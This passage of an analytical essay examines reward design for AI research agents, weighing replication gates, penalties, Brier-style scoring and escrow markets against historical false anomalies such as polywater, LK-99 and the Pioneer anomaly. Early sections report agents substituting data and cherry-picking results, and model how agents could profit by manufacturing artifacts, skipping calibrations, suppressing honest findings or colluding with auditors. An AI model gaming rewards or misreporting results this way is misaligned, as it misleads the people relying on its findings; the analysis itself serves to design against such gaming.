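They show that agents already substitute data, choose results by outcome and misplace numbers without an anomaly reward. Training on such a reward could therefore strengthen existing habits. Fabrication may be rarer, and checking only for it would miss the other behaviors.

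The two case studies also tentatively suggest that agents can behave well when reviewers punish overclaiming, whereas a reward for anomalies would encourage them to overclaim.

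## Does paying only after independent replication remove the incentive?

A replication gate withholds the anomaly reward until independent replication succeeds, which should stop most rewards for invented values and lucky scans. But an agent can still gain from manufacturing anomalies, depending on how often an artifact passes replication and what the agent loses when one fails.

### When a manufactured anomaly still pays

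Let R be the reward for an anomaly that replicates, P the penalty for one that doesn't, c the cost of manufacturing it and q the chance that it passes. On average, the agent gains if

qR > c + (1 − q)P

which is the same as

q > (c + P) / (R + P)

With R = 100, P = 20 and c = 1, the threshold is 21/120, or 17.5%. The agent loses 9 on average if it submits an artifact with a 10% chance of passing, and gains 15 on average if the chance is 30%.

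With no penalty, the threshold falls to c/R, or 1%. Withholding the reward is therefore a weak deterrent on its own when attempts take few resources. A penalty of 100 raises the threshold to about 50%, and a penalty of 1,000 raises it to 91%.

The agent doesn't need to know any of these numbers, because training favours whatever behaviour has earned more reward on average. For neglect, c can even be negative, because skipping a calibration saves time. No penalty helps when q is close to 1, as it may be for a shared error, because the agent then almost never incurs it.

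### What the penalty does to honest reports

The same arithmetic applies to an agent that has done nothing wrong. Suppose it measures carefully, finds an anomaly, and correctly estimates a 10% chance that the anomaly will replicate. With R = 100 and P = 20, reporting it loses 8 on average, so the agent does better by keeping quiet. OPERA published a result that some of its members thought premature, and a large penalty would have given the collaboration a reason to keep it private.

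The earlier example of 10,000 tests shows both effects. The original agent makes 8 true claims and 100 false ones. Suppose replication confirms 90% of the true claims and 5% of the false ones, and ignore the cost c.

| Agent | True claims | False claims | Claims that replicate | Total with no penalty | Total with a penalty of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 8 | 100 | 12.2 | 1,220 | −696 |
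| Triples its artifact rate | 8 | 300 | 22.2 | 2,220 | −3,496 |
| Catches 90% of its own artifacts | 8 | 10 | 7.7 | 770 | 564 |
| Reports nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even without a penalty, requiring independent replication raises the share of rewarded claims that are true from 7% to 59% for the original agent. But the agent still earns the most by being careless, and if it triples its artifact rate, the share falls to 32%.

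The penalty reverses the ranking, so the careless agent earns the least and the agent that looks for its own mistakes earns the most. That is a good argument for having a penalty. But the original agent, which was honest and produced artifacts in only 1% of its tests, would now earn more by reporting nothing. Training might well teach it to do that, since it is much easier to learn than careful checking.

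A designer could avoid some of this by asking the agent to state the probability p that its claim will replicate. A quadratic scoring rule, related to the Brier score that meteorologists use to grade forecasts, then rewards the agent with R(2p − p²) if the claim replicates and −Rp² if it doesn't. The agent earns the most on average, Rq², by stating the real chance q. If it honestly reports an anomaly with a 10% chance of replicating, it now gains 1 on average instead of losing 8.

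If the agents in the table state their average chance for every claim, the self-checking agent earns about 329, the careless one 160, the original one 138 and the silent one nothing. The silent agent no longer has an advantage, but the careless agent still earns slightly more than the original one.

### Google DeepMind's escrow proposal

The most developed proposal for a replication gate comes from Google DeepMind. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) outlines a market in which AI agents and human researchers trade data, ideas and laboratory time. When a new finding starts to earn royalties, a smart contract (a program that moves money when set conditions are met) locks some of them in escrow. The market then offers an independent laboratory a bounty to repeat the experiment. The discoverer receives the locked money only if the replication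 succeeds. If it fails, the system notifies anyone whose work depends on the finding.

Tomašev and colleagues would also pay a premium for proposals that challenge scientific consensus if experiments later validate them. This is close to rewarding anomalies only after replication, although they would also weigh likely impact, public benefit, cost and risk.

It matters that the escrow holds only some of the money. Suppose it holds 80 of the 100 and the agent keeps the other 20 whatever happens. With a penalty of 20 and a cost of 1, manufacturing an anomaly pays if

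20 + 80q > 1 + 20(1 − q)

or whenever q is above 1%. Paying a fifth of the reward early cancels the whole effect of the penalty. A strict gate would have to lock up everything.

The proposal's harshest penalty, seizing a stake deposited by the agent's institution, applies only to suspicious activity, so an honest agent risks less when it reports an uncertain anomaly. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that stored reasoning traces, data and code could reveal fraud or incompetence, but an agent that neglects its microscope may leave nothing suspicious in its logs. A designer could instead fine the agent for every missing calibration record, whether or not the anomaly replicates. This would discourage neglect without discouraging honest reports.

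Tomašev and colleagues warn that a discovering agent and an auditor could collude to validate a false result and share the escrow. They propose choosing auditors by cryptographic sortition, a tamper-proof lottery that anyone can check. The auditors would not know whose claim they were testing, and each would commit to a verdict before seeing the others'. This should make bribery difficult, but hiding the discoverer's identity won't work if only one laboratory could have made the measurement.

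Another weakness is what the paper calls the oracle problem. A smart contract can't observe a laboratory, so somebody has to report the replication, and that report could be false. Tomašev and colleagues want secure hardware inside the instruments to cryptographically sign each raw measurement, together with the time and the machine's settings. They acknowledge that someone could still feed a genuine sensor a false signal, and that the market may also need to verify where the chemical samples came from.

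Signed data would make it much harder to invent a resistance curve, but would do little about a faulty instrument. A drifting microscope would sign its wrong readings, and OPERA's master clock would have signed time stamps that were 73 nanoseconds early.

Tomašev and colleagues also stress that ideas are becoming almost free while physical tests remain expensive. In the example above, the market would have to fund 108 replications to confirm about seven true anomalies, or about 15 for each. They suggest having AI critics bet on proposals first to decide which ones deserve laboratory time.

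### An exchange that pays for accuracy

Bruce Knuteson designed a simpler system for human scientists ten years earlier. Knuteson (2016), in *Blunt Honesty, Incentives, and Knowledge Exchange*, describes a buyer who wants the answer to a specific question, such as which molecule will enable a certain reaction. The buyer gives a broker $100 plus a $100 deposit, and the seller submits an answer with a stake of $50. The broker keeps a fixed fee of $50. By an agreed date, the buyer must show whether the answer was right:

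- If it was right, the seller gets the stake back plus $50, and the buyer gets the deposit back.
- If it was wrong, the seller loses the stake, the buyer gets the deposit back, and $100 goes to charity.
- If the buyer can't provide enough evidence either way, the seller gets the stake back and $150 goes to charity.

The seller gains or loses $50, so selling pays only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. Knuteson observes that without a penalty, sellers would have an incentive to enter every available transaction, even if they knew nothing.

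The charity ensures that nobody profits from a wrong answer. The buyer and the broker decide together whether the seller was right, so a seller would have little reason to trust them if either could gain by ruling against her. A replication gate needs a similar rule, which is to pay laboratories the same fee whether they confirm an anomaly or refute it. A laboratory paid only for confirmations has a reason to confirm, and one paid only for refutations can run an insensitive test and report that it found nothing.

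People who profit from exposing mistakes can still be useful, as long as someone else judges the evidence. In *Bounty Hunters for Science*, Said (2025) reports that a scientist who uncovered misconduct in Alzheimer's research was working for short sellers, investors who bet that a share price will fall. Said proposes public bounties for exposing serious problems in federally funded research, modelled on a US financial regulator's programme that gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the resulting fines.

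Knuteson accepts that a penalty would discourage uncertain claims. In *The Solution to Science's Replication Crisis* (2016), he expects scientists to sell their solid results and publish the less robust ones in ordinary journals, where mistakes have milder consequences. An AI agent paid only after independent replication has no such alternative unless its designer provides one.

Some of those uncertain results would have been worth having. A reader who worked in the pharmaceutical industry, commenting on Andrew Gelman's blog post about the exchange, *Capitalist science*, said that companies will act on findings with a 5–10% chance of success. No rational seller would offer such findings under Knuteson's stakes.

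### What to fix before the replication starts

A replication requirement works only if everyone agrees beforehand on what would count as a successful replication. The claim needs to state the size and direction of the effect and the conditions under which it occurs. "Friction on this material is anomalous" is too vague, because another laboratory could confirm it with almost any odd reading. A better claim is that friction on this material, at this load and humidity, is 20% above the textbook value.

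The protocol should specify how the replicator will calibrate its instrument and which parts of the original experiment it must change. A replication of OPERA, for example, would have had to change the clock.

The criterion for a successful replication should include a minimum precision. Suppose a second laboratory finds friction 10% above the textbook value, with an uncertainty of 15%. That result is within one standard deviation of both the textbook value and the claimed 20% excess, so it passes if the rule is agreement with the original and fails if the rule is a clear departure from theory. The uncertainty should be small enough to distinguish 20% from zero, perhaps 4% or less. Anything less precise should count as no result, and the agent should neither gain nor lose, as in Knuteson's exchange.

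The number of replication attempts also matters. An artifact with a 5% chance of passing one replication has an 18.5% chance of passing at least one of four. That exceeds the 17.5% threshold if the agent incurs the penalty only once, after the last failure.

Finally, the designer or a lottery should choose the replicator, not the agent that made the claim. The agent could learn to favour laboratories that tend to agree with it, perhaps because they buy the same faulty tips.

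### Preregistering for a model that doesn't exist yet

Researchers can record these decisions by preregistering the study, which means filing a time-stamped plan before they collect the data. The original agent can then explore freely, because the replication is what tests the claim. The replicator needs the plan because it could otherwise try several analyses and pick one that supports the claim or one that doesn't.

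Preregistration depends on the data not existing yet. With a language model, researchers can relabel the same text in minutes, so they could find a prompt that gives the result they want and preregister it afterwards. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* proposes a way to prevent this. Researchers finalise their method on current models, then preregister it along with a rule for which future models qualify. They run the final analysis on the first qualifying model released after that, so they can't tune their prompt to it in advance.

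The researchers tested the idea on two questions with known answers. One was how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which should be none. The other was how often, in pairs of food diaries from consecutive days, the second day was lower in calories, which should be about half the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models and looked for combinations that produced a false effect.

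Six of the 23 false effects found with the peer reviews reappeared on the next model, as did 12 of the 44 found with the diaries. When the researchers preregistered their own experiment, one of seven reappeared. The median wait for a new model was about ten days. Checking effects on the next model detected real ones about as well as repeating the analysis on the same model.

The diary result is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers counted a false effect whenever a model chose the second day in at least 53 of the 100 pairs. A model guessing at random would do that about 31% of the time, so about 69% of such effects would disappear on the next model by chance alone, compared with the 73% observed. The comparison is rough because the models weren't guessing, but the test may mostly show that chance results often don't repeat. The researchers deliberately chose a sensitive threshold,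 and they report that the method still worked well at most others.

Their results also give rare estimates of q. About 26–27% of the false effects passed, which is above the 17.5% threshold, so tuning prompts would still be worthwhile under the rewards used earlier. The penalty would have to rise from 20 to about 36 to remove that incentive. When the researchers simulated someone choosing the most promising combination to preregister, up to 40% passed. At that rate, the penalty would have to be 65.

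Waiting for a newer model does not by itself prevent false results. Four of the six models released after the preregistration could still produce a false effect with at least one of the 11 combinations, so a researcher who was free to search could have found it. Preregistration removes that freedom, but the method would not reveal a biased sample because it changes only the model and reuses the same text.

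### Why replication failed to rescue simulated laboratories

A well-known simulation by Smaldino and McElreath seems to count against paying only after independent replication. The simulated laboratories drifted towards careless work, and letting them retest published findings slowed the decline but did not stop it.

Their payoffs look severe enough to stop it. A laboratory earned 1 for publishing a new finding and 0.5 for publishing a replication, whatever the outcome. It earned a further 0.1 if another laboratory confirmed its finding, and lost 100 if the replication failed. Journals published every replication, and laboratories initially devoted up to half of their studies to replicating others.

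Three other assumptions probably explain the result. Laboratories received their payoff on publication and kept it if nobody retested the finding. New laboratories copied the laboratory with the highest payoff in a random sample of ten, so carelessness could spread as long as some careless laboratories escaped detection. The replicators came from the same population, so they could become careless too.

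In this model, the probability q that a false finding passes replication equals the replicator's false-positive rate. If the replicators cut their effort to a fifth, q would rise from 5% to 20%, just above the 17.5% threshold.

A strict gate changes two of the three assumptions, because it gives no reward before replication and tests every claim it rewards. The third depends on whether the designer keeps the replicators careful. If their reward depends on how many replications they complete, training could teach them to skip calibrations too.

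In the later model from *The natural selection of good science* (2020), replication alone does not produce good science, though it can help sustain it when combined with good theory. If the original laboratory is penalized heavily for a failed replication, replication dies out. Requiring replication before payment can prevent that, but then the designer has to pay for the replications.

### Who can judge the replicator?

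The sociologist Harry Collins raised a more basic objection, which he called the experimenter's regress. If two laboratories disagree, at least one has probably made a mistake. To find out which, we need to know whose equipment works, and the obvious test is whether it gives the right answer, which is what the laboratories disagree about. Voleti (2021), in *Experimenter's Regress*, quotes Collins as saying that the regress continues "ad infinitum".

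Collins's main example was Joseph Weber, a physicist who announced in 1969 that he had detected gravitational waves, ripples in space and time that general relativity predicts. Weber used large aluminium bars that a passing wave should make vibrate, and reported that bars far apart had responded at the same moments. The signals were much stronger than physicists expected. Other groups built detectors and found nothing, but Weber could always reply that their detectors were not good enough. Collins argued that the experiments alone could not settle the dispute.

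Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher of science, replied in 1994 that physicists had good ways to judge the detectors without knowing the answer. One was calibration, in which Weber's critics gave their bars small electrical pulses of known energy and checked that the detectors registered them. The critics also analysed their data with both Weber's preferred method and their own, and found no signal with either.

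Weber also made a mistake unrelated to anyone's views on gravitational waves. He reported simultaneous signals from two detectors, but Nautilus recounts that the recordings turned out to have been made four hours apart. A real wave would travel between the detectors in milliseconds. By 1975, physicists generally agreed that he had not substantiated his claim.

Collins did not accept that calibration settled the matter, because it assumes that an electrical pulse affects the bar as a gravitational wave would, which nobody could check at the time. On his Cardiff University page, he suggests that Weber could have defended his claim for longer by rejecting electrical calibration.

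Franklin's answer seems good enough for most claims that would reach a replication gate. Before testing the disputed material, the microscope laboratory could measure a set of reference samples, one of which secretly has 20% more friction than the rest. If the laboratory identifies that sample and then finds nothing unusual in the disputed material, its negative result should count. The designer can set this requirement in advance without knowing whether the anomaly is real. Collins's objection is still partly valid when a claimed effect is so new that nobody can make a reference sample.

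Gravitational waves do exist, but the ones physicists first detected directly in 2015, with far more sensitive instruments, were much too weak for Weber's bars to have picked up. A gate that rewarded the claim "gravitational waves exist" would eventually have paid for Weber's artifact, unless it also specified the strength of his signals.

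## Which false anomalies have passed independent replication?

OPERA's November repeat involved one team and one detector, but separate teams have also confirmed false anomalies. Those teams shared something, such as a recipe, a type of detector or a way of selecting data, and the error lasted until somebody changed what they shared.

### Polywater

In 1961 Nikolai Fedyakin, a physicist in the Soviet city of Kostroma, noticed that water behaved strangely in very thin tubes, and Boris Deryagin, a chemist in Moscow, took up the work. Water vapour that condensed in tubes less than a tenth of a millimetre wide seemed to form a new liquid that was denser than ordinary water, evaporated less readily and melted at a lower temperature. Western chemists named it polywater because they suspected that its molecules had linked into a polymer.

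Deryagin lectured in Britain and the United States between 1966 and 1968, and laboratories there began to make the liquid too. Slate (2013) describes one American scientist, the writer's great-uncle, who left condensed water in the tubes for about 18 hours, then drew out the polywater drop by drop with a syringe. Over several months he collected a gram or two and confirmed its unusual viscosity, density, freezing point and melting point.

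The most persuasive confirmation came in June 1969 from Ellis Lippincott, a spectroscopist at the University of Maryland. His team measured which infrared wavelengths polywater absorbed and, according to The Skeptic's *Nothing but a Dirty Film?*, found no match among 100,000 other spectra. Distillations, the Science History Institute's magazine, adds that the team found traces of silicon and sodium but thought the amounts too small to matter. Scientists published more than 160 papers on polywater in 1970 alone.

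The liquid was ordinary water with impurities dissolved in it. Dissolved substances generally make water denser, slow its evaporation and lower its melting point, so contamination could produce much of what the laboratories had confirmed. The laboratories all used the same kind of narrow tube, which yielded too little liquid for a thorough chemical analysis. The Skeptic mentions an early replicator who confirmed some of Deryagin's results but warned that nobody could rule out an impure solution until larger amounts were available.

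Dennis Rousseau, a chemist at Bell Labs, looked for a known substance with the same spectrum as polywater. Time's *Doubts about Polywater* recounts that he played handball, wrung out his T-shirt, evaporated the sweat and put the residue in a spectrometer. Its spectrum resembled polywater's. Deryagin replied that his first samples might have been impure, but that polywater kept its properties after purification. Physics Today's *Anomalous water* (1973) reported that he now agreed with his opponents that impurities explained the results.

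The error lasted about 12 years. If the replication test had been for a second laboratory to make the liquid and measure its density, the error would have been rewarded many times.

### LK-99

In July 2023 a South Korean team announced that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, was a superconductor at room temperature and ordinary pressure. A superconductor has no electrical resistance and expels magnetic fields. The team's evidence included a sharp fall in resistance near 378 kelvin (105 °C).

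The LK-99 recipe heats a lead mineral that contains sulfur with a copper compound, and it leaves some copper sulfide in the product. When copper sulfide cools through about 385 kelvin, its crystal structure changes. *First order transition in Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O* (2023) found that the resistivity of pure copper sulfide fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 during this change. The resistance of a mixture of LK-99 and copper sulfide changed sharply at the temperature given in the original report, but it never reached zero.

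LK-99's superconductivity did not pass replication, but some of the anomalies behind the claim did. *Synthesis and characterisation of LK-99* (2023) surveyed the replication attempts that August and found that none had reproduced superconductivity. *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* (2023) followed the published recipe closely and found similar electrical and magnetic effects. A sample made without copper sulfide showed none of these anomalies and was an extremely good insulator, with a resistivity above 10¹¹ ohm-centimetres. Pure copper sulfide reproduced the magnetic and electrical transitions.

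Another group made LK-99 by the usual method and washed out the copper sulfide with ammonia. *The characteristics of LK-99 by Cu2S removal using ammonia solution* (2023) describes the remaining material as a diamagnetic semiconductor, meaning magnets repel it weakly and it conducts electricity poorly.

Replicators who followed the LK-99 recipe faithfully were more likely to reproduce the copper sulfide impurity and the false signal. Whether LK-99 passed a replication test would have depended on how the claim was worded. The claim that resistance falls to zero would have failed, but the claim that it falls sharply near 378 kelvin would have passed in any laboratory whose sample contained enough copper sulfide. Researchers found the likely cause within weeks, partly because many groups could make the material and tried at once.

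### The 17 keV neutrino

In 1985 John Simpson, a physicist at the University of Guelph, reported that about 3% of tritium decays released a neutrino with a mass of 17 keV, about a thirtieth of the mass of an electron. The standard theory gave neutrinos no mass.

Tritium undergoes beta decay, in which a nucleus emits an electron and a neutrino that share a fixed energy, Q. If the neutrino has a mass m, creating it takes at least that much energy, so the electron can carry off at most Q − m. A small share p of heavy neutrinos would therefore add a second, shorter spectrum to the usual one:

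electron spectrum = (1 − p) × spectrum for massless neutrinos + p × spectrum for heavy neutrinos

The sum has a slight kink at Q − m. For tritium, Q is 18.6 keV, and Simpson saw a kink at 1.5 keV. He later reduced his estimate of p to about 1%. Jaros (1992) calculated in *Searches for Massive Neutrinos in Nuclear Beta Decay* that such a small share would change the spectrum by only about half a per cent, so physicists would need to measure its shape to about 0.1% to be certain.

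*Selectivity and the Production of Experimental Results* (Franklin, 1998) recounts that five groups tried to replicate the 17-keV neutrino result within a year, and all failed. In 1989, Simpson and his student Andrew Hime reported new evidence, and other groups then did too. A 1991 summary was headlined *Four of five new experiments claim evidence for 17-keV neutrinos*. The claim would probably have failed a replication requirement in 1985 and met it in 1991.

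Jaros listed results from about 20 experiments, including these:

| Group | Decaying material | Detector | Share of heavy neutrinos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guelph, 1989 | Tritium | Germanium crystal | 1.11 ± 0.14% |
| Oxford, 1991 | Sulphur-35 | Silicon crystal | 0.78 ± 0.09% |
| Berkeley, 1991 | Carbon-14 | Germanium crystal | 1.2 ± 0.3% (updated) |
| Zagreb, 1991 | Germanium-71 | Solid-state detector | 1.6 ± 0.8% |
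| Tokyo, 1992 | Nickel-63 | Magnetic spectrometer | below 0.1% |
| Argonne, 1992 | Sulphur-35 | Silicon crystal, with a magnetic guide | −0.04 ± 0.08 ± 0.08% |

Every positive result came from a solid-state detector, a crystal that absorbs a particle and measures its energy. Magnetic spectrometers, which sort electrons by how far a magnetic field bends their paths, never showed the kink. But the type of detector can't be the whole explanation, because the kink was also absent from some solid-state experiments, and the positive ones had different faults.

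At Oxford, Hime and Nick Jelley had placed metal baffles in front of their detector to block stray electrons. Physics Today's *In Old and New Experiments, the 17-keV Neutrino Goes Away* (1993) explains that about 1% of the electrons bounced off the baffles and lost some energy, nearly always less than 20 keV. This distorted the spectrum in just the region where the kink should have been. *On the strength of the evidence for the 17 keV neutrino* (1992), a reanalysis of the data by two outside physicists, had found that a distortion remained but no longer looked like a heavy neutrino. Hime paid little attention to the criticism at first, partly because he and Simpson had seen the signal at Guelph without baffles.

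The Argonne experiment changed Hime's mind. It used the same kind of source and detector as Oxford but guided the electrons with a magnetic field instead of baffles, and it found no signal. To show that they could detect a real effect, the Argonne physicists added a little carbon-14 to their source, which distorted the spectrum by about as much as the heavy neutrino should. Their analysis put the contamination at 1.4 ± 0.1%, and a separate measurement gave 1.34%. Hime then recalculated the Oxford result with the baffles included and found that the data fitted just as well without a heavy neutrino.

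The Berkeley detector held the carbon-14 inside its germanium crystal, so it had no baffles. An outer ring of the crystal served as a guard, so the electronics could reject decays near the edge. In *Search for a 17 keV Neutrino using a 14C-Doped Germanium Detector*, Wietfeldt, Norman and colleagues (1994) found that decays under the groove between the centre and the ring often split their charge between the two. The electronics rejected a decay only if the ring received at least 20 keV, so many split decays stayed in the data, recorded with too little energy. The spectrum of these decays ended near 140 keV, almost exactly where a 17 keV neutrino would have put the kink.

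This fault had persisted through three more Berkeley runs that seemed to confirm the first. Wietfeldt and colleagues withdrew the result but could not be certain they had found its cause, because a second measurement did not reproduce the signal even with the old rejection threshold. *Constraints on the Active and Sterile Neutrino Masses from Beta-Ray Spectra* (2015) lists other causes in sulphur-35 experiments, including energy the electrons lost inside the source.

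Simpson thought it "very peculiar" that such different arrangements should produce the same false signal. Part of the explanation may be that the groups knew what they were looking for. Most fitted a theoretical curve to a smooth spectrum, and many small instrumental distortions can resemble a 1% share of heavy neutrinos if the analyst can adjust the fit. At Berkeley, for example, the fit was good above 100 keV but poor over a wider range.

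Franklin gives a clearer example of how much the choice of range mattered. In 1985, a Tokyo group found no kink in its sulphur-35 data. Simpson reanalysed the data using only the points within about 4 or 5 keV of the expected kink, and found one. The physicist Douglas Morrison later showed that Simpson had fitted a straight line to a small fluctuation above the kink, and that points outside Simpson's range lay many standard deviations from that line.

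The early failures to replicate were not fully reliable either. Most groups using magnetic spectrometers had to correct the shape of their spectra, and a statistical study by Giovanni Bonvicini showed that such corrections could hide a kink as well as imitate one. The second Tokyo experiment avoided this problem by collecting so much data around the expected energy that no smooth correction could hide a sharp kink. By 1993, eight years after Simpson's paper, few physicists still believed in the particle, although nobody had yet explained the original Guelph results.

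### The Θ+ pentaquark

Protons and neutrons each contain three quarks. In 2003, the LEPS experiment in Japan reported a particle made of four quarks and an antiquark, with a mass about 1.6 times that of a proton. Physicists called it the Θ+ (theta-plus).

Such a particle would decay too quickly to see directly, so physicists calculate its mass from the particles it might have decayed into and look for a narrow peak in a histogram of the results.

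Other teams soon found the peak. *Experimental Evidence for the Pentaquark* counts at least ten positive experiments, with various beams, energies and detectors. One result from CLAS, a detector at Jefferson Lab in Virginia, had a significance of 7.8 sigma. However, all the experiments had small samples, and physicists did not fully understand their backgrounds.

*Reviewing the Evidence for Pentaquarks* compares the positive results with 16 experiments that found nothing, using a well-known particle called the Λ(1520) as a yardstick. LEPS claimed 19 Θ+ events in data that contained 25 Λ(1520) decays. HERMES, a German experiment, had 51 Θ+ events and 850 Λ(1520) decays, a ratio of 6%, the lowest of the six positive results compared. BaBar, a large experiment in California, recorded 100,000 Λ(1520) decays. Even at a ratio of 6%, it would have had about 6,000 Θ+ events, but it found none. BaBar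 collided different particles, which might have made the Θ+ rarer, but only a very large difference would explain finding none.

CLAS repeated two of the positive experiments with much more data. One was the German experiment SAPHIR, which had reported a 4.8 sigma signal and a production rate of 300 nanobarns. *Search for Θ+(1540) pentaquark in high statistics measurement* puts the rate at no more than 0.8 nanobarns. The CLAS team also applied SAPHIR's selection rules to its own data and still found no sign of the particle.

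The other was CLAS's own earlier experiment. *A Bayesian analysis of pentaquark signals from CLAS data* (2007) gives the significance of that experiment's peak as 5.2 sigma. *Have Pentaquark States Been seen?* reports that about seven times as much data, from the same reaction and energy range, contained no significant peak. Because the detector had not changed, a systematic error in it would have affected the new data too. The original peak was therefore more likely a chance fluctuation, perhaps one that the analysis had enlarged.

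An analysis can inflate an excess through its cuts, the rules that decide which events to keep. Suppose physicists expect 25 background events near a certain mass and find 40. The excess is (40 − 25)/√25, or three sigma. They then try a cut that removes 20% of the background. On average it should also remove 8 of the 40 events, but by luck it removes only 3. The expected background is now 20, the count is 37, and the excess is 3.8 sigma. If another such cut removes only 3 more events, the excess rises to 4.5 sigma.

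Each cut has a 3–5% chance of being that lucky. Physicists who choose among dozens of reasonable cuts after looking at the peak could well find two lucky ones, each with a respectable justification. Another team can then do the same with its own data, aiming for the mass in the first result. Larger samples help because luck removes a much smaller share of the events.

Franklin describes a direct test of this effect on another supposed particle, which would decay into an electron and a positron. Three detectors had produced evidence for it, but the results were hard to reproduce. The EPOS II group split its data at random and tuned its cuts on one half until it had a five-sigma peak. The same cuts produced no peak in the other half. The test shows that tuning can produce a result as strong as several of those reported for the Θ+. It does not prove that the Θ+ teams tuned their cuts, and no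 single fault explains all their peaks.

Most physicists stopped believing in the Θ+ after the first CLAS repeats in 2005. *The Physics of the B Factories* (2014) quotes a verdict that the repeats had "clearly shown the original positive claims in those two cases to be wrong." But according to *Experimental Review on Pentaquarks* (2007), LEPS continued to report evidence, in a part of the reaction that CLAS covered less well. *History and Geography of Pentaquark Searches* (2022) argues that the second CLAS repeat does not exclude the particle.

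### The Pioneer anomaly

NASA launched Pioneer 10 and Pioneer 11 in the early 1970s, and both left the outer planets behind in roughly opposite directions. Engineers tracked their speed from the Doppler shift of their radio signals. In 1998 John Anderson and his colleagues reported that both craft were slowing slightly more than gravity could explain. Anderson, Lau and colleagues, in *Search for a Standard Explanation of the Pioneer Anomaly*, give the extra acceleration towards the Sun as

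a = (8.74 ± 1.33) × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared

The value is more than six times its uncertainty. In 2002 Craig Markwardt, working independently of Anderson's team, published a confirmation for Pioneer 10. Theorists proposed changes to the law of gravity.

Heat was an obvious possible cause. Radiation carries momentum, so a spacecraft that radiates more heat in one direction recoils in the opposite direction. The force is the excess power divided by the speed of light. For a craft of about 250 kilograms, an excess of around 65 watts would be enough to produce the anomaly, and each Pioneer's plutonium generators produced more than 2,000 watts of heat.

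Anderson and colleagues considered heat as a cause and rejected it because the thermal models available at the time did not fit their data. Plutonium has a half-life of about 88 years, so a thermal force should fade, but *A Route to Understanding of the Pioneer Anomaly* says that 11.5 years of data did not support this. Yet the plutonium's output falls by only about 9% over that time, which is easy to miss. Over the full 30 years of tracking, it would fall by 21%.

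The two Pioneer spacecraft showed the same anomaly because they shared a design. Both kept a large dish antenna pointed at the Earth, which from that distance is almost the same direction as the Sun. More heat escaped from the side behind the dish, so both craft recoiled towards the Sun even though they were travelling in opposite directions. Their agreement had seemed to count against a fault. *Thermal Analysis of the Pioneer Anomaly* (2008) took it as a sign of a common origin and asked whether the cause might be new physics, though it did not rule out heat.

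Turyshev, Toth and colleagues (2012), in *Support for the thermal origin of the Pioneer anomaly*, used the original design documents and the temperatures the spacecraft had sent back to build a detailed model of its heat flow. The recoil force they calculated from the model matched the anomaly in size, direction and change over time. They also used the Doppler data to make a separate estimate of the thermal force, which did not differ significantly from the model's. Turyshev had been one of Anderson's co-authors when the team rejected the thermal explanation.

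*On the possible onset of the Pioneer anomaly* (2015), however, combines two other models and attributes only about 12% of the acceleration to heat. The 2012 explanation seems much stronger because it uses far more detail about the spacecraft and also accounts for the gradual change.

Further analyses of the Doppler data could not have shown whether the anomaly came from the spacecraft's own heat or from a new force. Markwardt's work was a good check on Anderson's calculations, but both used signals from the same spacecraft, so even a correct calculation would include the recoil from its heat. Tracking a probe with a different shape could have distinguished the two causes.

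### What the replications shared

| Case | Claim to accepted explanation | What the replications shared | What broke the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polywater | 1961–1973 | Material: liquid from narrow tubes, in tiny amounts | Comparison with known impure substances |
| LK-99 | July–November 2023 | Recipe | Samples without copper sulfide, and copper sulfide alone |
| 17 keV neutrino | 1985–1993 | Instrument type, and fits to small distortions in a smooth curve | Much more data near the kink, and a path for electrons without baffles |
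| Θ+ pentaquark | 2003–2005 | Analysis choices: small samples, flexible cuts and a mass to aim for | Repeats with several times as much data |
| Pioneer anomaly | 1998–2012 | Spacecraft design | A heat model from design documents and telemetry |

None of these errors required fraud. Rousseau, who tested the sweat, later wrote that scientists can create such errors by losing their objectivity. That may describe polywater and some of the pentaquark peaks, but it doesn't fit the Pioneer team well, since they looked for a thermal cause early and had too little data to find it. An AI agent that reported every reading honestly could have earned an anomaly reward in several of these cases, even if the reward required independent replication.

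The table can't be used to estimate how often replication fails, because it includes only errors that were eventually found. It leaves out false claims that replication stopped at once, which would make replication look better, and errors still undiscovered, which would make it look worse. It could also include other famous mistakes, such as N-rays, a non-existent radiation that many French scientists reported seeing in the early 1900s.

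The dates are probably misleading too. A claim of a room-temperature superconductor or a new kind of matter attracts many sceptics with money and equipment. If two laboratories agreed on a slightly odd friction value, a third might never check it.

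## How independent must replications be?

The laboratories that confirmed polywater all used the same kind of narrow tube, so another replication with that kind of tube would have done little to expose the contamination. An extra replication helps less when the replicators share more artifacts.

### A model from reliability engineering

Engineers who install backup equipment face a similar problem. Suppose a pump fails on 1% of the occasions when a plant needs it, and the plant installs two. If the pumps failed independently, both would fail on one occasion in 10,000. But a flood or a bad batch of seals can stop both at once. The beta-factor model, which the nuclear, railway and process industries use widely, attributes a fraction β of each pump's failures to such common causes. With β = 0.1, the chance that both pumps fail is

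0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011

This is about 11 times the chance for independent pumps. Nearly all of it comes from the common causes, so a third identical pump would hardly help.

Backup software has the same weakness, since every copy of a program contains the same bugs. In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) adapt the model to software in digital control systems. They emphasise the coupling mechanism, the link that lets one cause make several components fail. In replication, this link might be a shared supplier, recipe or piece of analysis code.

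For a replication gate, let s be the fraction of artifacts that all the replicators share, and let f be the chance that any other artifact passes one replication. The share of artifacts that pass k replications is then

s + (1 − s)f^k

More replications shrink only the second term, so the share of artifacts that pass never falls below s. With s = 0.05 and f = 0.1, 14.5% of artifacts pass one replication and 5.1% pass three.

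Suppose also that only one claim in a thousand is true, and that each replication has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect. The table shows the results when a claim must pass every replication.

| Replications | Artifacts that pass (s = 0.05) | Passing claims that are true (s = 0.05) | Artifacts that pass (s = 0.001) | Passing claims that are true (s = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.8% |
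| 2 | 6.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 20% |
| 4 | 5.0% | 0.8% | 0.1% | 27% |
| 10 | 5.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 10% |

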